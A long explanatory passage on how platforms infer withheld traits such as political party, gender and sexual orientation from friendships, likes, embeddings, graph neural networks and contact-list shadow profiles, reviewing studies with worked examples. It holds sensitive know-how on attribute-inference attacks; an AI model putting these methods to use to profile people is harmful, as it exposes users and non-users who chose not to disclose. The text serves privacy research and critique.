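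The program chose among 70 cities and, for 57% of test users, named one where the user had lived. When it guessed only for the half of users it was most confident about, it was right more than 90% of the time. Averaged over cities, employers and university majors, it beat the best method based on friends alone by 7 percentage points and the best based on reviews alone by 22. Friends were therefore more useful than reviews, which added a modest amount.

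Gong and Liu tested the program on about 1,050 people in each trial, who had all listed one of the most common cities, employers or majors and had reviewed at least five items. Only 8% of the users in their data had listed one of the 70 cities. The program was less accurate for people with few reviews, and Ana has reviewed nothing.

### When friends' labels fail but friendships don't

The "most common label" baseline described earlier comes from Zheleva and Getoor's work on private profiles. They also tested methods on real data by hiding the trait for half of the users and then guessing it. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

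| Method | Country (Flickr) | Gender (Facebook) | Political views (Facebook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 27.7 | 50.0 | 56.5 |
| Neighbour vote | 28.4 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| LINK | 56.5 | 68.6 | 58.1 |
| Groups | 63.5 | 73.4 | 45.2 |

The Flickr data covered 9,179 users of the photo-sharing site from 55 countries. The Facebook data came from first-year students at a small college, 965 of whom had stated their political views. For every trait, the neighbour vote was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. None of the methods helped much with political views, even on the easier task of separating liberals from everyone else. At this college, then, the platform might have learned almost nothing about Ana's politics from her eight friends who support party A.

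Groups were often more revealing than friends. On Flickr, Zheleva and Getoor found that small groups and groups whose members mostly came from one country were the most useful. Using only the more informative groups, they predicted the country of about half of the private users with 83.6% accuracy. One user claimed to be from all over the world but belonged to a group named after a Mexican magazine, and was most likely from Mexico. The Facebook data contained no groups, so the researchers treated students with the same favourite book, film or music as a group.

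LINK used the same friendships as the neighbour vote, yet it guessed gender correctly 68.6% of the time, while the neighbour vote did no better than chance. Unlike the neighbour vote, LINK ignores the friends' own labels. It represents each user as a row of zeros and ones, with a column for every person in the network and a 1 in the column of each friend. A classifier, such as a logistic regression, then learns a weight for each column from users whose trait is public. To guess Ana's trait, the platform adds up the weights of her friends.

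Suppose one of these friends is Dora, who has never stated her gender. If most of Dora's friends with known genders are women, a tie to Dora is evidence that Ana is a woman. In a simple version of LINK, for a network with as many labelled women as men, Dora's weight is

log((*w* + 1) / (*m* + 1))

where *w* and *m* are the numbers of women and men among her labelled friends. Adding 1 to each avoids dividing by zero. If Dora has 29 female friends and 9 male ones, the ratio is 30/10, so a tie to her triples the odds that Ana is a woman. Dora's own gender doesn't appear in the formula.

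### Monophily

Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, explain why this works. A group's homophily index, *h*, is an average, and its members can vary widely around it. Some women have mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, and the same is true of men. Altenburger and Ugander call a wide spread of such preferences monophily, "love of one".

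To measure it, they suppose that each woman *i* has her own underlying preference *h*ᵢ, the share of her friends who would be women if chance played no part. These preferences average *h* across all women, and their variance is

Var(*h*ᵢ) = φ*h*(1 − *h*)

The number φ measures how much people of the same gender differ in their preference for female or male friends. If φ is 0, every woman has the same preference, and the proportion of women among their friends varies only by chance, as the number of heads varies when several people toss coins. If φ is 1, every woman befriends either only women or only men. Altenburger and Ugander estimate φ from how much more the observed proportions vary than they would by chance. They estimate it separately for men in the same way.

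They applied this to the Facebook friendships of students at 97 American colleges in September 2005. They excluded three women's colleges from the original collection of 100, along with students whose gender was unknown, on average about 8% of each network. At most colleges *h* was close to the gender's share of the student body, so average homophily was slight. Preferences still varied significantly more than chance would explain in all 97 networks, for both women and men.

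Amherst College, with 1,015 women and 1,017 men in its network, was typical. Its *h* was 0.55 for women and 0.51 for men, against 0.50 expected by chance, and φ was 0.04 for both. Even this small φ implies that the preferences of women at Amherst had a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 0.10, so many women had preferences near 45% or 65%. For a woman with 79 friends, the average across the colleges, it makes the observed proportion of female friends about twice as variable as chance alone would.

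Monophily makes friends of friends similar even where friends are not. Imagine a network that is half women and half men. Regardless of their own gender, half of its members have 80% female friends and the other half have 20%. On average, women have as many male friends as female ones, so there is no homophily and the neighbour vote predicts gender no better than chance. But if Ana is friends with someone whose friends are 80% women, there is an 80% chance that she is a woman. Two friends of the same person share a gender with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

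In this invented network φ is 0.36. If φ were 0.04, as at Amherst, two friends of the same person would match only about 52% of the time, so a single friend is a weak clue. LINK works because it adds up clues from dozens of friends, each of whom has dozens of friends.

Altenburger and Ugander compared four methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random woman and a random man in the right order. The neighbour vote and a form of label propagation, which rely on friends being alike, did little better than guessing at Amherst. LINK and a vote among friends of friends both did well. Across the 97 colleges, the neighbour vote worked better where homophily was stronger, and the vote among friends of friends where monophily was stronger.

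Real networks differ in many ways at once, so the researchers also generated artificial ones in which they could set homophily and monophily separately. With homophily and no monophily, all four methods predicted gender well. With monophily and no homophily, the neighbour vote and label propagation had no predictive power, but LINK and the vote among friends of friends still performed well. A trait can therefore be predictable from a network even without homophily.

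This also explains Zheleva and Getoor's odd result, at least for gender. Altenburger and Ugander measured only gender, so the evidence for other traits is thinner. LINK's success with countries on Flickr may have a similar cause, since only 23.5% of ties there joined users from the same country, but nobody in these studies measured φ for country or political party.

### What hiding a trait achieves

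Suppose all ten of Ana's friends delete their party from their profiles. The neighbour vote now has no labels to count, so its guess falls back to the base rate. But the platform can still use her friends' other friends, some of whom list a party. Say the two parties are equally popular. For eight of Ana's friends, 60% of the other friends who list a party list party A, and for the remaining two, 40% do. Each of the eight multiplies Ana's odds of supporting A by 0.6/0.4, and each of the two divides them by the same amount. Her odds are then 1.5⁶, about 11 to 1, or a probability of 92%. As before, this estimate is too confident if her friends all belong to one circle.

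Asking more people to hide their labels gives limited protection. Hiding nine labels in ten at random lowered the accuracy of He and colleagues' method by only about three percentage points in their invented example. They therefore concluded that protection would require choosing carefully which labels or friendships to hide. Gayo-Avello's program worked from labels on a small fraction of 1% of users.

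Limiting what people can say about their friendships may not work either. In a survey of American schools that Altenburger and Ugander also studied, each student could name at most five male and five female friends. This rule strongly limits how far students can appear to favour their own gender, but not who can name them as a friend. If every girl in a school names the same student, naming that student is a strong clue that someone is a girl. The researchers could still predict gender accurately at the school they examined most closely.

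Friend-of-friend methods depend on the platform knowing who is connected to whom. Ana can't remove her ties, because they came from her friends' address books, and the same method could be used on someone with no account. Hal Abelson, an MIT computer scientist quoted in Metro Weekly, drew a similar lesson from "Gaydar", saying that it undermined the whole idea of protecting privacy by giving people control over their information. Ana's friends could also give her politics away without disclosing their own or hers.

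## How learned user representations capture resemblance

The neighbour vote and LINK work only if the platform knows who Ana's friends are. A platform can also compare her behaviour with that of people she has never met. To do this, it usually learns a user embedding, a list of numbers for each user, from behaviour or ties. Users with similar behaviour or ties get similar lists. Researchers also call the list a vector, because its numbers can serve as coordinates that place users near or far from one another.

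Platforms use embeddings to decide what to show people. In *TwHIN*, a paper on Twitter's own system, El-Kishky, Markovich and colleagues (2022) mention app and video recommendations at Google Play and YouTube, search at Airbnb and suggestions at Pinterest. These embeddings can reveal users' politics, even though the engineers who build the systems don't need to know them.

### Factoring a table of likes

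Suppose Ana, still silent about politics, starts liking pages on the platform. The table covers her and five other users, none of whom know one another. A 1 means that the user has liked that page.

| | Baking | Choral music | Motor racing | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eva | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Femi | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goran | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ivo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

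Factoring the table means replacing it with a short list of numbers for each user and another for each page. To recover an entry, one multiplies the user's list by the page's list, item by item, and adds the products. This sum is the dot product of the two lists. The program looks for lists whose dot products come as close as possible to the original table. With two numbers per list, the standard method, singular value decomposition, gives (0.5, 0.5) for both baking and choral music, and (0.5, −0.5) for both motor racing and fishing. The users get these lists:

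| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Eva | 1 | 1 |
| Femi | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Goran | 1 | −1 |
| Hana | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ivo | 1.5 | −0.5 |

For Ana and baking, the calculation is 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the table. For Ana and motor racing, it is 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and fishing gives the same result. Two numbers are too few to record that Ana likes racing but not fishing, so the short version puts both halfway between liking and not liking. It gets 16 of the 24 entries exactly right and is off by 0.5 on the other eight.

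The first number is half the number of pages a user likes. The second is positive for people who lean towards baking and choral music and negative for people who lean towards racing and fishing. The program found these two kinds of page without being told about them, because people who like one page of a pair tend to like the other.

Suppose Eva lists party A, Goran lists party B, and the other four list nothing. A simple classifier can put a boundary midway between the two labelled users, at zero on the second number, and predict party A for everyone above it. It assigns Ana and Femi to party A, and Hana and Ivo to party B. If those four vote that way, two labels were enough to predict all of their votes correctly, although the factoring never used anyone's party.

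This works only because a taste for baking and choral music happens to go with party A among these six people. Otherwise, the second number would still separate the bakers from the racing fans but would be useless for guessing votes. In real data a trait rarely lines up with one number, so the classifier learns from many labelled users how much weight to give each number. It also needs a user to have liked some pages. Before Ana liked any, her row and vector were all zeros, which put her exactly on the boundary.

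### What Facebook Likes gave away

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, 2013) applied this method to 58,466 American volunteers and 55,814 things they had liked on Facebook. They reduced each person's row of Likes to 100 numbers, or 30 for traits recorded for fewer people. They used logistic regression to predict traits with two values from these numbers, and tested each model on people left out of the fitting.

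The AUC was 0.95 for distinguishing African American from white users, 0.93 for men and women, 0.88 for gay and straight men, and 0.85 for Democrats and Republicans. It was lower for lesbian and straight women (0.75), and lowest for whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21 (0.60). The article's abstract describes the model as correctly distinguishing gay from straight men "in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of one gay and one straight man, so this figure is an AUC, not the share of men the model would classify correctly.

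Very few of the predictive Likes referred directly to the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied on popular pages that were each only slightly informative, such as those for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. A Like for curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Kosinski and colleagues point out that someone who avoids explicitly gay content may still reveal his orientation. Even one randomly chosen Like gave a prediction better than chance, and each further Like helped a little less than the one before.

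Some traits that people wouldn't think of as public could be predicted surprisingly well. Predicted and measured scores for openness, a personality trait, had a correlation of 0.43, while the scores of people who take the same personality test twice correlate at only about 0.50. Predictions of the other personality traits were less accurate by this standard.

The volunteers had all used a Facebook app that offered psychological tests, and their average age was under 26. The researchers judged ethnicity from profile pictures. They took sexual orientation from a profile field in which users said whom they were interested in, so the 0.88 for gay and straight men comes only from men who had filled it in.

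### Placing people by whom they follow

Factoring finds whatever patterns best reproduce the table, and somebody checks afterwards whether a trait lines up with them. A researcher who knows in advance which trait is of interest can build the model around it. Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, did this for political ideology on Twitter. He gave every user, and every politician, party or news outlet the user might follow, a position on a single line. The chance that user *i* follows account *j* is

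P(*i* follows *j*) = logit⁻¹(αⱼ + βᵢ − γ(θᵢ − φⱼ)²)

where θᵢ is the user's position and φⱼ is the account's. The number αⱼ allows for the account's fame, since far more people follow a president than an obscure member of Congress, and βᵢ allows for the user's interest in politics. γ sets how much distance matters. The function logit⁻¹(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose γ is 1 and the fame and interest terms add up to 1. A user in the same place as the account then has a 73% chance of following it, and a user two units away has a 5% chance.

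The program estimates all of these numbers by searching for values that make the recorded follows likely. It starts with left-wing politicians at −1 and right-wing ones at +1, so that left and right fall on their usual sides of the line. It does not use anything people write. For members of the US Congress, the estimated positions correlated at about 0.95 with positions calculated from their votes. Within each party the correlation was weaker, 0.55 for Republicans and 0.61 for Democrats, so the method was better at telling the parties apart than at ranking their members.

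Barberá also matched 2,707 ordinary users to public records of campaign donations. Among those to the left of the median voter, 98% had given to Democrats, and among those to the right, 90% had given to Republicans. Campaign donors are likely to hold firmer views than most people and to follow politicians accordingly, which makes their party easier to infer. Nearly 33 million accounts followed at least one of the 318 American political accounts he chose, but he kept fewer than 1% of these followers. To be kept, a user had to be active, live in the United States, follow at least three of the political accounts and have mentioned Obama or Romney several times before the 2012 election. Ana would not have been in the sample if she followed no politicians.

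The choice of accounts determines what the line measures. Barberá used only accounts with a clear political profile because patterns across all of Twitter could reflect some other trait that people share with those they follow. A single line also suits some countries better than others. In Britain, the Liberal Democrats and the Conservatives had almost the same position on it, perhaps because the two parties were governing together at the time.

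### Random walks as sentences

A program can turn a network of friends into something very like text, even though the network has no table of likes. Methods for learning word vectors rely on the observation that words with similar meanings tend to appear near the same words. DeepWalk, as El-Kishky and colleagues summarise it, applies this idea to networks. It starts at one user, steps to one of her friends at random, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on, writing down each name to produce a sequence that might read "Ana, Lena, Omar, Lena, Priya". It generates a great many of these sequences, then treats each one as a sentence and each person as a word.

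It then learns the vectors with a method called skip-gram. Each person has a word vector, used when she is the word in question, and a surroundings vector, used when she appears near another word. For each pair of people who appear near each other in a walk, the program adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the dot product of the first person's word vector and the second's surroundings vector, and it lowers the dot product for pairs drawn at random. Suppose Ana and Priya have never met but have many friends in common. Their walks pass through the same people, so the training pushes their word vectors in the same direction, and the two vectors end up close together.

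Another method, node2vec, adds a setting for how the walk moves. At one extreme the walk explores the area around its starting point before going further (breadth-first), and at the other it moves further away from the start (depth-first). So two analysts who choose different settings can get different vectors and different neighbours for Ana from the same list of friendships.

Skip-gram can learn without friendship data. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, applied it to Reddit, a site divided into communities on particular subjects. They treated each community as a word and the people who commented there as the words around it. From 5.1 billion comments posted by 34.7 million users between 2005 and 2018, they learned 150 numbers for each of the 10,006 largest communities, using only the record of who had commented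 where and none of the text.

To find a political direction among the 150 numbers, they subtracted the vector of r/democrats from that of r/Conservative. They did the same for nine other pairs of communities that were close to each other and differed in nearly the same way, such as the question forums for supporters of Clinton and of Trump, and averaged the results. A community's political score measures how far its vector points in this average direction. They found directions for age and gender in the same way, starting from r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups for age and from r/AskMen and r/AskWomen for gender.

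The scores mostly agreed with outside evidence. For communities devoted to an occupation, the gender score had a correlation of 0.89 with that occupation's gender split in a national survey. Communities whose descriptions named a political side nearly always scored on that side. For city communities, the correlation between political scores and the 2016 presidential vote was only 0.39. Waller and Anderson stress that the scores measure social associations, not individual characteristics. A community's masculine score does not establish the gender of any given member.

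They also explain how two communities can be close without sharing any members. If many users of r/trucks and many users of r/golf also comment in r/AskMen, the training may put r/trucks near r/golf. They cite a simulation by Schlechtweg and colleagues in which skip-gram gave this kind of indirect overlap more weight than direct overlap. Words that shared only their surroundings got vectors pointing in almost the same direction, closer together than the vectors of words that occurred together. A person's nearest neighbour in an embedding may therefore be somebody with whom she has never shared a friend, a page or a forum.

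### Averaging neighbours' vectors

Graph neural networks combine a person's own data with data about those around her. Each person begins with a vector of whatever is on record, such as the pages she likes. In every round, the program gathers the vectors of her neighbours and combines them with her own. In a widely used version, which Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *From Beats to Breaches*, set out, the update is

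*h*ᵥ(new) = φ(*W* Σ *h*ᵤ + *b*)

The sum Σ runs over person *v* and all her neighbours. The program learns the weights *W* and *b* from examples, and φ is a simple function that lets the network capture patterns a weighted sum would miss. Other versions average the vectors instead of adding them.

Suppose Ana has liked no pages, so her vector is all zeros. Eight of her ten friends have 0.5 as their second number, like Femi, and two have −0.5, like Hana. Averaging the eleven second numbers, including Ana's own zero, gives 3/11, or 0.27. Ana's own vector gave the classifier no information about her, but with the boundary at zero, it now predicts party A from the average.

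Label propagation also averages over friends, but it passes along only a score for each party. A graph neural network passes along whole vectors and learns which parts of them matter. It can therefore predict Ana's party even if none of her friends list one, as long as enough other users do. The first round uses information from her friends, and the second adds information from their friends. After too many rounds, all users' vectors become nearly the same, a problem known as oversmoothing, so these networks usually use only a few rounds.

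### Twitter's embedding

TwHIN, the embedding that El-Kishky and colleagues built for Twitter, covered more than a billion users, tweets, advertisers and other items, connected by over a hundred billion links such as follows, replies, retweets, favourites and ad clicks. Each item and each kind of link had its own vector. To score how plausible it was that a user follows an account, the program added the vector for "follows" to the user's vector and took the dot product of the result with the account's vector. Training raised this score for real links and lowered it for fake ones, made by replacing one end of a real link with a random item of the same type.

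Twitter then used the vectors as inputs to other systems. In a live test, they cut the cost of each conversion (a purchase or another action the advertiser wanted) by 10.3%. They also improved search results and suggestions of accounts to follow. One vector per person was too crude for suggesting accounts to somebody with several unrelated interests. When the engineers represented each user by a mixture of several vectors instead, the first ten suggestions included 3.70% of all the relevant accounts, up from 0.58%.

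El-Kishky and colleagues also tested the vectors on a task they were not designed for, predicting whether a tweet was offensive. They added the tweet author's vector to a language model that read the text. A score summarising precision and recall at every cut-off rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on one collection of tweets and fell from 0.73 to 0.72 on another. This was an academic experiment, and Twitter did not use the vectors to detect offensive tweets. But a system of this kind could judge the same words differently depending on whom their author follows and what she clicks on.

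The program has no history from which to learn a new account's vector. The engineers could start with random numbers or with the average of the vectors of everything the account is linked to, adjusted for the kind of link. If Ana's platform used the average and counted links from her friends' address books, it would place her near them before she had liked any pages.

### Resembling strangers

When the platform counts Ana's friends as votes, the evidence comes from people she knows, but in the table of likes it came from Eva and Goran, whom she has never met. If Eva had listed party B and Goran party A, the predictions for the other four users would all flip, and the platform would predict that Ana supports party B even though she had done nothing differently. What her liking for baking implies about her politics therefore depends on what strangers have disclosed. Advertisers rely on the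 same similarity between users when they look for "lookalikes" of their existing customers.

Connection and resemblance are easy to confuse, because friends tend to like the same things and an embedding can draw on both. Ana could in principle ask her friends to hide their parties or stop sharing their address books, but she can't ask anything of the strangers she resembles because she has no way of knowing who they are.

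Some methods infer traits from a person's own posts. *GraphProfiler*, the 2026 profiler that maps the jobs, places and relationships a person mentions, used the language model GPT-4o to guess the age and sex of 208 Reddit users and was right 84.6% of the time. It also listed the posts behind each guess, typically about 3% of what the person had written. From these posts alone, the language model still got the trait right 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. In a blind check, human judges said the listed posts supported the inference in 85% of their ratings, against 33% for random posts.

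A user in that position could read the few posts behind the inference and delete them. This method also depends on strangers, because the language model can interpret her posts only after training on text that other people wrote. But anyone can see why a post about a thesis deadline suggests a student. By contrast, the platform could truthfully tell Ana that it took her for a supporter of party A because she likes baking and choral music. She could unlike those pages, but she liked them because she bakes and sings.

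Public playlists fall somewhere in between. Cecconello and colleagues tried to infer the habits and personalities of 739 Spotify users from over 10,000 playlists they had made public. They described each playlist by 111 numbers, such as averages of the songs' tempo and popularity. They then linked any two playlists that shared at least one song, whoever had made them, and used a graph neural network to pass these numbers along the links. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the possible values of each trait.

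| Trait | Random guessing | Best method without links | Best method with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks alcohol | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Smokes | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Neuroticism | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Openness | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Every method beat random guessing, but no score was high enough to justify confidence about a particular listener. Linking a person's playlists to those of strangers slightly improved predictions of some traits and worsened predictions of others, particularly openness. Most of what the program could infer came from the person's own playlists, once it had learned how other people's playlists related to their traits.

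### The objection from filling in missing values

One could argue that embeddings and trained models deserve no special concern. A program computes Ana's vector from records of what people did, and anyone who holds those records could guess her party directly, as a statistician fills in a blank survey answer from the others. On this view, the records are the problem, and training a model on them makes nothing worse.

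*Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?* (Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an attacker can infer a hidden trait by querying a company's graph neural network. The attack is "black-box", meaning the attacker can see the network's answers but not its inner workings. He knows the ordinary facts about 100 people and wants to learn a hidden one about each. He fills in a guess for each person and asks for a prediction. A correct guess should make the network's answer more confident, so he keeps the guess that produces the most confident answer and repeats the process with the remaining people.

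For comparison, the researchers also filled in the blanks without using the network. They started with random values, then repeatedly replaced each blank with a combination of the values around it, restoring the known values after every round. For traits with two values, this did as well as querying the network, or up to 4% better, when the attacker didn't know the hidden trait for anyone. When the attacker already knew it for half the people, querying the network helped, by 21% on Cora, a dataset of linked scientific papers. For traits measured on a numerical scale, the best method on each of the two datasets used the network. This fits poorly with the paper's general conclusion that such access reveals no more than filling in the blanks.

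Even where the conclusion holds, it applies only to an attacker who already has the other facts. Embeddings are also available to people who never had the underlying records. At Twitter, a team working on advertisements or search could look up a user's vector by her identification number without needing her follows or clicks. Anyone with a copy of the vectors and the party affiliations of a few hundred users could fit a classifier like the one that separated Eva from Goran, then apply it to everybody else. Olatunji and colleagues describe a similar earlier attack, in which the attacker learns to infer a trait from the embeddings of one network and applies the method to the published embeddings of another. They consider it hard to carry out, since companies rarely reveal the internal workings of their models and the attacker needs similar data that includes the trait.

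A classifier fitted to one set of vectors also fails on another if the coordinates have changed. El-Kishky and colleagues found that retraining TwHIN from scratch moved the vectors a great deal, because each run begins with random numbers. That would have broken every system that used them, so Twitter began each new version from the previous one, and the vectors barely moved. The company therefore didn't have to refit its own models, and a political classifier fitted to an older version of the vectors would also have kept working.

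Researchers reuse embeddings as well. *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse* (2023), a study of how Reddit users discuss universal basic income, places communities on scales of age, gender, politics and affluence using an embedding that represents each community as 150 numbers. The study leaves out comments from communities the embedding doesn't cover, which suggests that the vectors were ready-made. These vectors describe communities rather than people, so they pose less risk to any one person, but user vectors are just as easy to share.

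In *Taipan*, Song and Palanisamy (2026) describe an attack that needs neither the company's model nor its embeddings. The attacker starts with a different network in which the traits are known. It might come from a public research collection, a data-sharing agreement, a data broker or a leak such as the LinkedIn breach, which exposed about 165 million accounts. The attacker trains a program on this network to predict several traits at once, so that what it learns about one can help with another, while separating traits that would interfere with each other. The attacker then runs the program on the target network, where the sensitive traits are missing, and adjusts it to that network by treating its most confident guesses as true.

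Song and Palanisamy report that this works even when the two networks are quite different. Their result supports the objection's claim that the data is at fault, since the attacker never has access to a trained model. But he doesn't have the target's sensitive traits either, so a company could not have stopped him by removing them before sharing its network. The attack depends on friends being alike. Song and Palanisamy tested it only on networks with homophily and left other networks for later work, so it is unclear how well it would infer a trait such as gender, which friends of friends often reveal better than friends do.

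## People who disclose nothing: partial and full shadow profiles

Ana has an account but has told the platform almost nothing. Her brother Tomas has never opened an account or agreed to the platform's terms. Six users have his phone number in their address books and have let the app read them, so the platform has some evidence about him too.

*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) distinguishes partial from full shadow profiles. A partial shadow profile contains information about users that they chose not to share, such as a guess at Ana's party. A full shadow profile describes someone who has no account, such as Tomas.

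Full shadow profiles depend on uploaded contact lists. The platform compares the phone numbers and email addresses in each list with those of its users. It treats a match as a tie between two users, which is how it found Ana's ten friends. An entry that matches nobody probably belongs to a non-user, and if the same number appears in six lists, the platform can treat it as one person with six ties. If five of those six users list party A, the neighbour vote works for Tomas as it does for Ana. But the platform sees only those of his friends who have joined and shared their lists, and unless he joins too, it has little chance of finding out whether its guess was right.

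Platforms have collected these lists on a large scale. By 2014 more than a billion people used Facebook's phone app. According to Sarigol and colleagues, the app's terms let it read the contacts on a user's phone, including how often the user had called or emailed each one.

### Predicting ties between two non-members

Suppose Tomas has a colleague, Greta, who has no account either. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a platform could use only its members' friendships and address books to work out that two such people know each other. At the time, Facebook asked new members for their email passwords so that it could copy their contacts.

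The researchers had no data on real non-members, so they simulated them. They took the Facebook friendships of students at five American universities and treated each university as a complete community, with some students as members and the rest as non-members. Since nobody knew exactly how people decide to join, they tried five rules, ranging from students joining independently to circles of friends joining in waves. They then assumed that some members had uploaded their address books, revealing their friendships with non-members. The program had to infer which non-members were friends with each other.

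It considered only pairs of outsiders who had at least one member friend in common. For each pair it counted the members who knew both people and measured how closely their member friends were connected to one another. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, turned these numbers into a probability that the two knew each other. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the two people share more than three friends, to reach a prediction, and the forest combines the predictions. The researchers trained it on four universities and tested it on the fifth, so it could not learn the peculiarities of the test network.

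*You are who knows you*, a shorter account of the study by Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, reports an AUC above 0.85 at four of the five universities for all but one of the joining rules, when at least half of the students were members and at least 40% of members shared their address books. The program did worst at Caltech, which had by far the smallest and densest network.

The researchers also checked the highest-scoring pairs, taking as many pairs as there were real friendships to find. At three of the universities, and for three of the joining rules, at least 40% of these pairs were friends. Because the number of pairs equals the number of friendships, precision and recall are equal, so the program also found at least 40% of the friendships. Heidelberg University's press release, *What Online Social Networks May Know about Non-members* (2012), describes this as a 20-fold improvement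 on guessing. Up to 60% of the selected pairs were still not friends, despite the high AUC, because friendships were so rare. At four of the universities, the ratio of friendships to unconnected pairs ranged from 2 per 10,000 to 3 per 100.

All the "non-members" in this experiment were Facebook users. Horvát and colleagues cite two surveys in which students on and off such sites differed in age, ethnicity and gender, but not in life satisfaction, social trust or concern about privacy. Neither survey measured how sociable the two groups were. If people who stay off a platform tend to have friends who also stay off it, the program would do worse with them than it did with these students.

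An inferred tie between Tomas and Greta would give the platform another route for passing labels along, even though nobody had reported the tie. The tie itself doesn't reveal Tomas's politics.

### Friendster: guessing what users withheld

Sarigol and colleagues tried to infer a personal trait rather than a friendship. They used data from Friendster, a social network older than Facebook. The Internet Archive had copied its public pages before the site dropped its social networking functions. Among the first 20 million accounts, most of them American, 3,431,335 had public profiles, with about 11 million friendships between them.

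Users could say on their profiles what they were looking for, such as "Dating Women" or "Relationship with Men". The researchers combined these answers with each user's gender to sort people into groups such as straight men and lesbians. More than half of the users had stated no such interest, and the researchers tested their predictions on 1,027,400 who had.

The labels are rough. About two in five of the women who stated an interest were labelled bisexual because they had ticked options for both men and women. That share is surprisingly high, and some of these women may have filled in the form without much thought.

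To simulate users who withhold their orientation, the researchers gave every user the same chance of having disclosed it. They varied this chance, the partial disclosure parameter *R*, from 0.1 to 0.9 and drew ten random sets of disclosers for each value. They hid everyone else's profile details but kept the friendships. The researchers trained a random forest on the disclosers and used it to predict the orientation of the others. Its inputs were the numbers of people of each gender, relationship status and orientation among a user's friends, friends of friends and people one step further away, with extra weight for friends who had many friends in common with the user.

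For lesbian users, who made up 2% of the test population, precision rose as high as 60% but recall stayed between 2% and 4%. On a platform with 10,000 users, 200 of them lesbians, a program with 60% precision and 3% recall would flag ten people, six of them correctly, and miss the other 194 lesbians.

To compare groups of different sizes, Sarigol and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the predictions agree with the truth beyond what chance would produce:

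κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The κ statistic has the same form as Newman's assortativity coefficient. In the earlier test of 1,000 users, 82% of the guesses about party A were right. The program flagged 24% of users as supporters of party A, and 30% of users supported it, so random flagging at the same rate would have been right 0.24 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.70, or about 60%, of the time. That gives a κ of 0.55.

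The researchers then fitted a straight line to κ as *R* increased and called its slope the privacy leak factor. It was 0.24 for gay men and 0.02 for straight men, so raising the share of disclosers from 10% to 90% would raise κ by about 0.19 for gay men and hardly at all for straight men. Gay men who disclosed nothing therefore lost more privacy than straight men did when other people disclosed. Not every minority had a larger leak factor, since it was also only 0.02 for lesbians.

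Once about 30% of users disclosed their orientation, it made little difference which 30% they were. But the researchers always picked the disclosers at random, whereas real users choose whether to disclose.

### Friendster: guessing about people who had not joined

Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so Sarigol and colleagues could treat everyone who joined after a given point as a non-user, without inventing a rule for who joins. They divided the users into insiders and outsiders at nine points in the site's growth, from 10% inside to 90%.

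A second disclosure parameter, ρ, was the share of insiders who had given Friendster their contact lists. The data did not record which insiders had done this, so the researchers assumed values of 50%, 70% and 90%. They considered 90% the most realistic because people readily accept an app's terms.

The researchers first trained a random forest on the insiders, using only facts about the people around them, because a platform has no age or gender on file for a non-user. They then deleted the ties between outsiders and any insider who had not shared a contact list. Finally, the random forest predicted the orientation of each outsider who still had at least one tie. The table gives the privacy leak factors for both tests.

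| Group | Share of users with a stated orientation | Users who withheld it | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight men | 47% | 0.02 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| Straight women | 23% | 0.04 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Bisexual women | 16% | 0.06 | 0.30 to 0.35 |
| Bisexual men | 9% | 0.09 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Gay men | 4% | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Lesbians | 2% | 0.02 | about 0 |

In the column for users who withheld their orientation, the factor measures how much κ rises as more users disclose theirs. In the column for non-users, it measures how much κ rises as more people join, and the ranges cover the three assumptions about contact lists. Non-users as a whole became more predictable as the network grew, with a factor of 0.12 when half of the members shared their contact lists and 0.16 when 90% did.

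The contrast between gay and straight men reverses for non-users, with the factor at about 0.1 for gay men and 0.2 for straight men. The finding that gay men lose more privacy through other people's decisions therefore holds for users of the site but not, by this measure, for non-users.

Sharing more contact lists raised recall much more than precision, since the program can't classify anyone whom no list mentions. Non-users were also easier to classify when their friends had many friends on the site.

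With 60% of users inside the network and 90% of them sharing their lists, the program correctly classified 52% of the non-users who had at least one tie to a member. Straight men made up 47% of users with a stated orientation, so labelling every non-user a straight man would probably have been right nearly as often. The program identified only 9% of gay male non-users when about a tenth of their visible friends were gay men, but it did clearly better when the proportion was between a fifth and a half.

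Gizmodo's *Even If You Don't Use Social Networks, They Still Know Stuff* made the results sound more dramatic. It reported that algorithms could predict the sexual orientation of people who weren't on the site with 60% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Neither number describes accuracy across the population. Always guessing "straight man" would have been right far more than 5% of the time. The figures look more like the precision and base rate for one of the small groups. The 60% precision for lesbians came from the test on Friendster's own users, and the program missed at least 96% of the lesbians in that test. Gizmodo also listed occupation and political affiliation among the facts the data revealed about non-users, but Sarigol and colleagues predicted only orientation.

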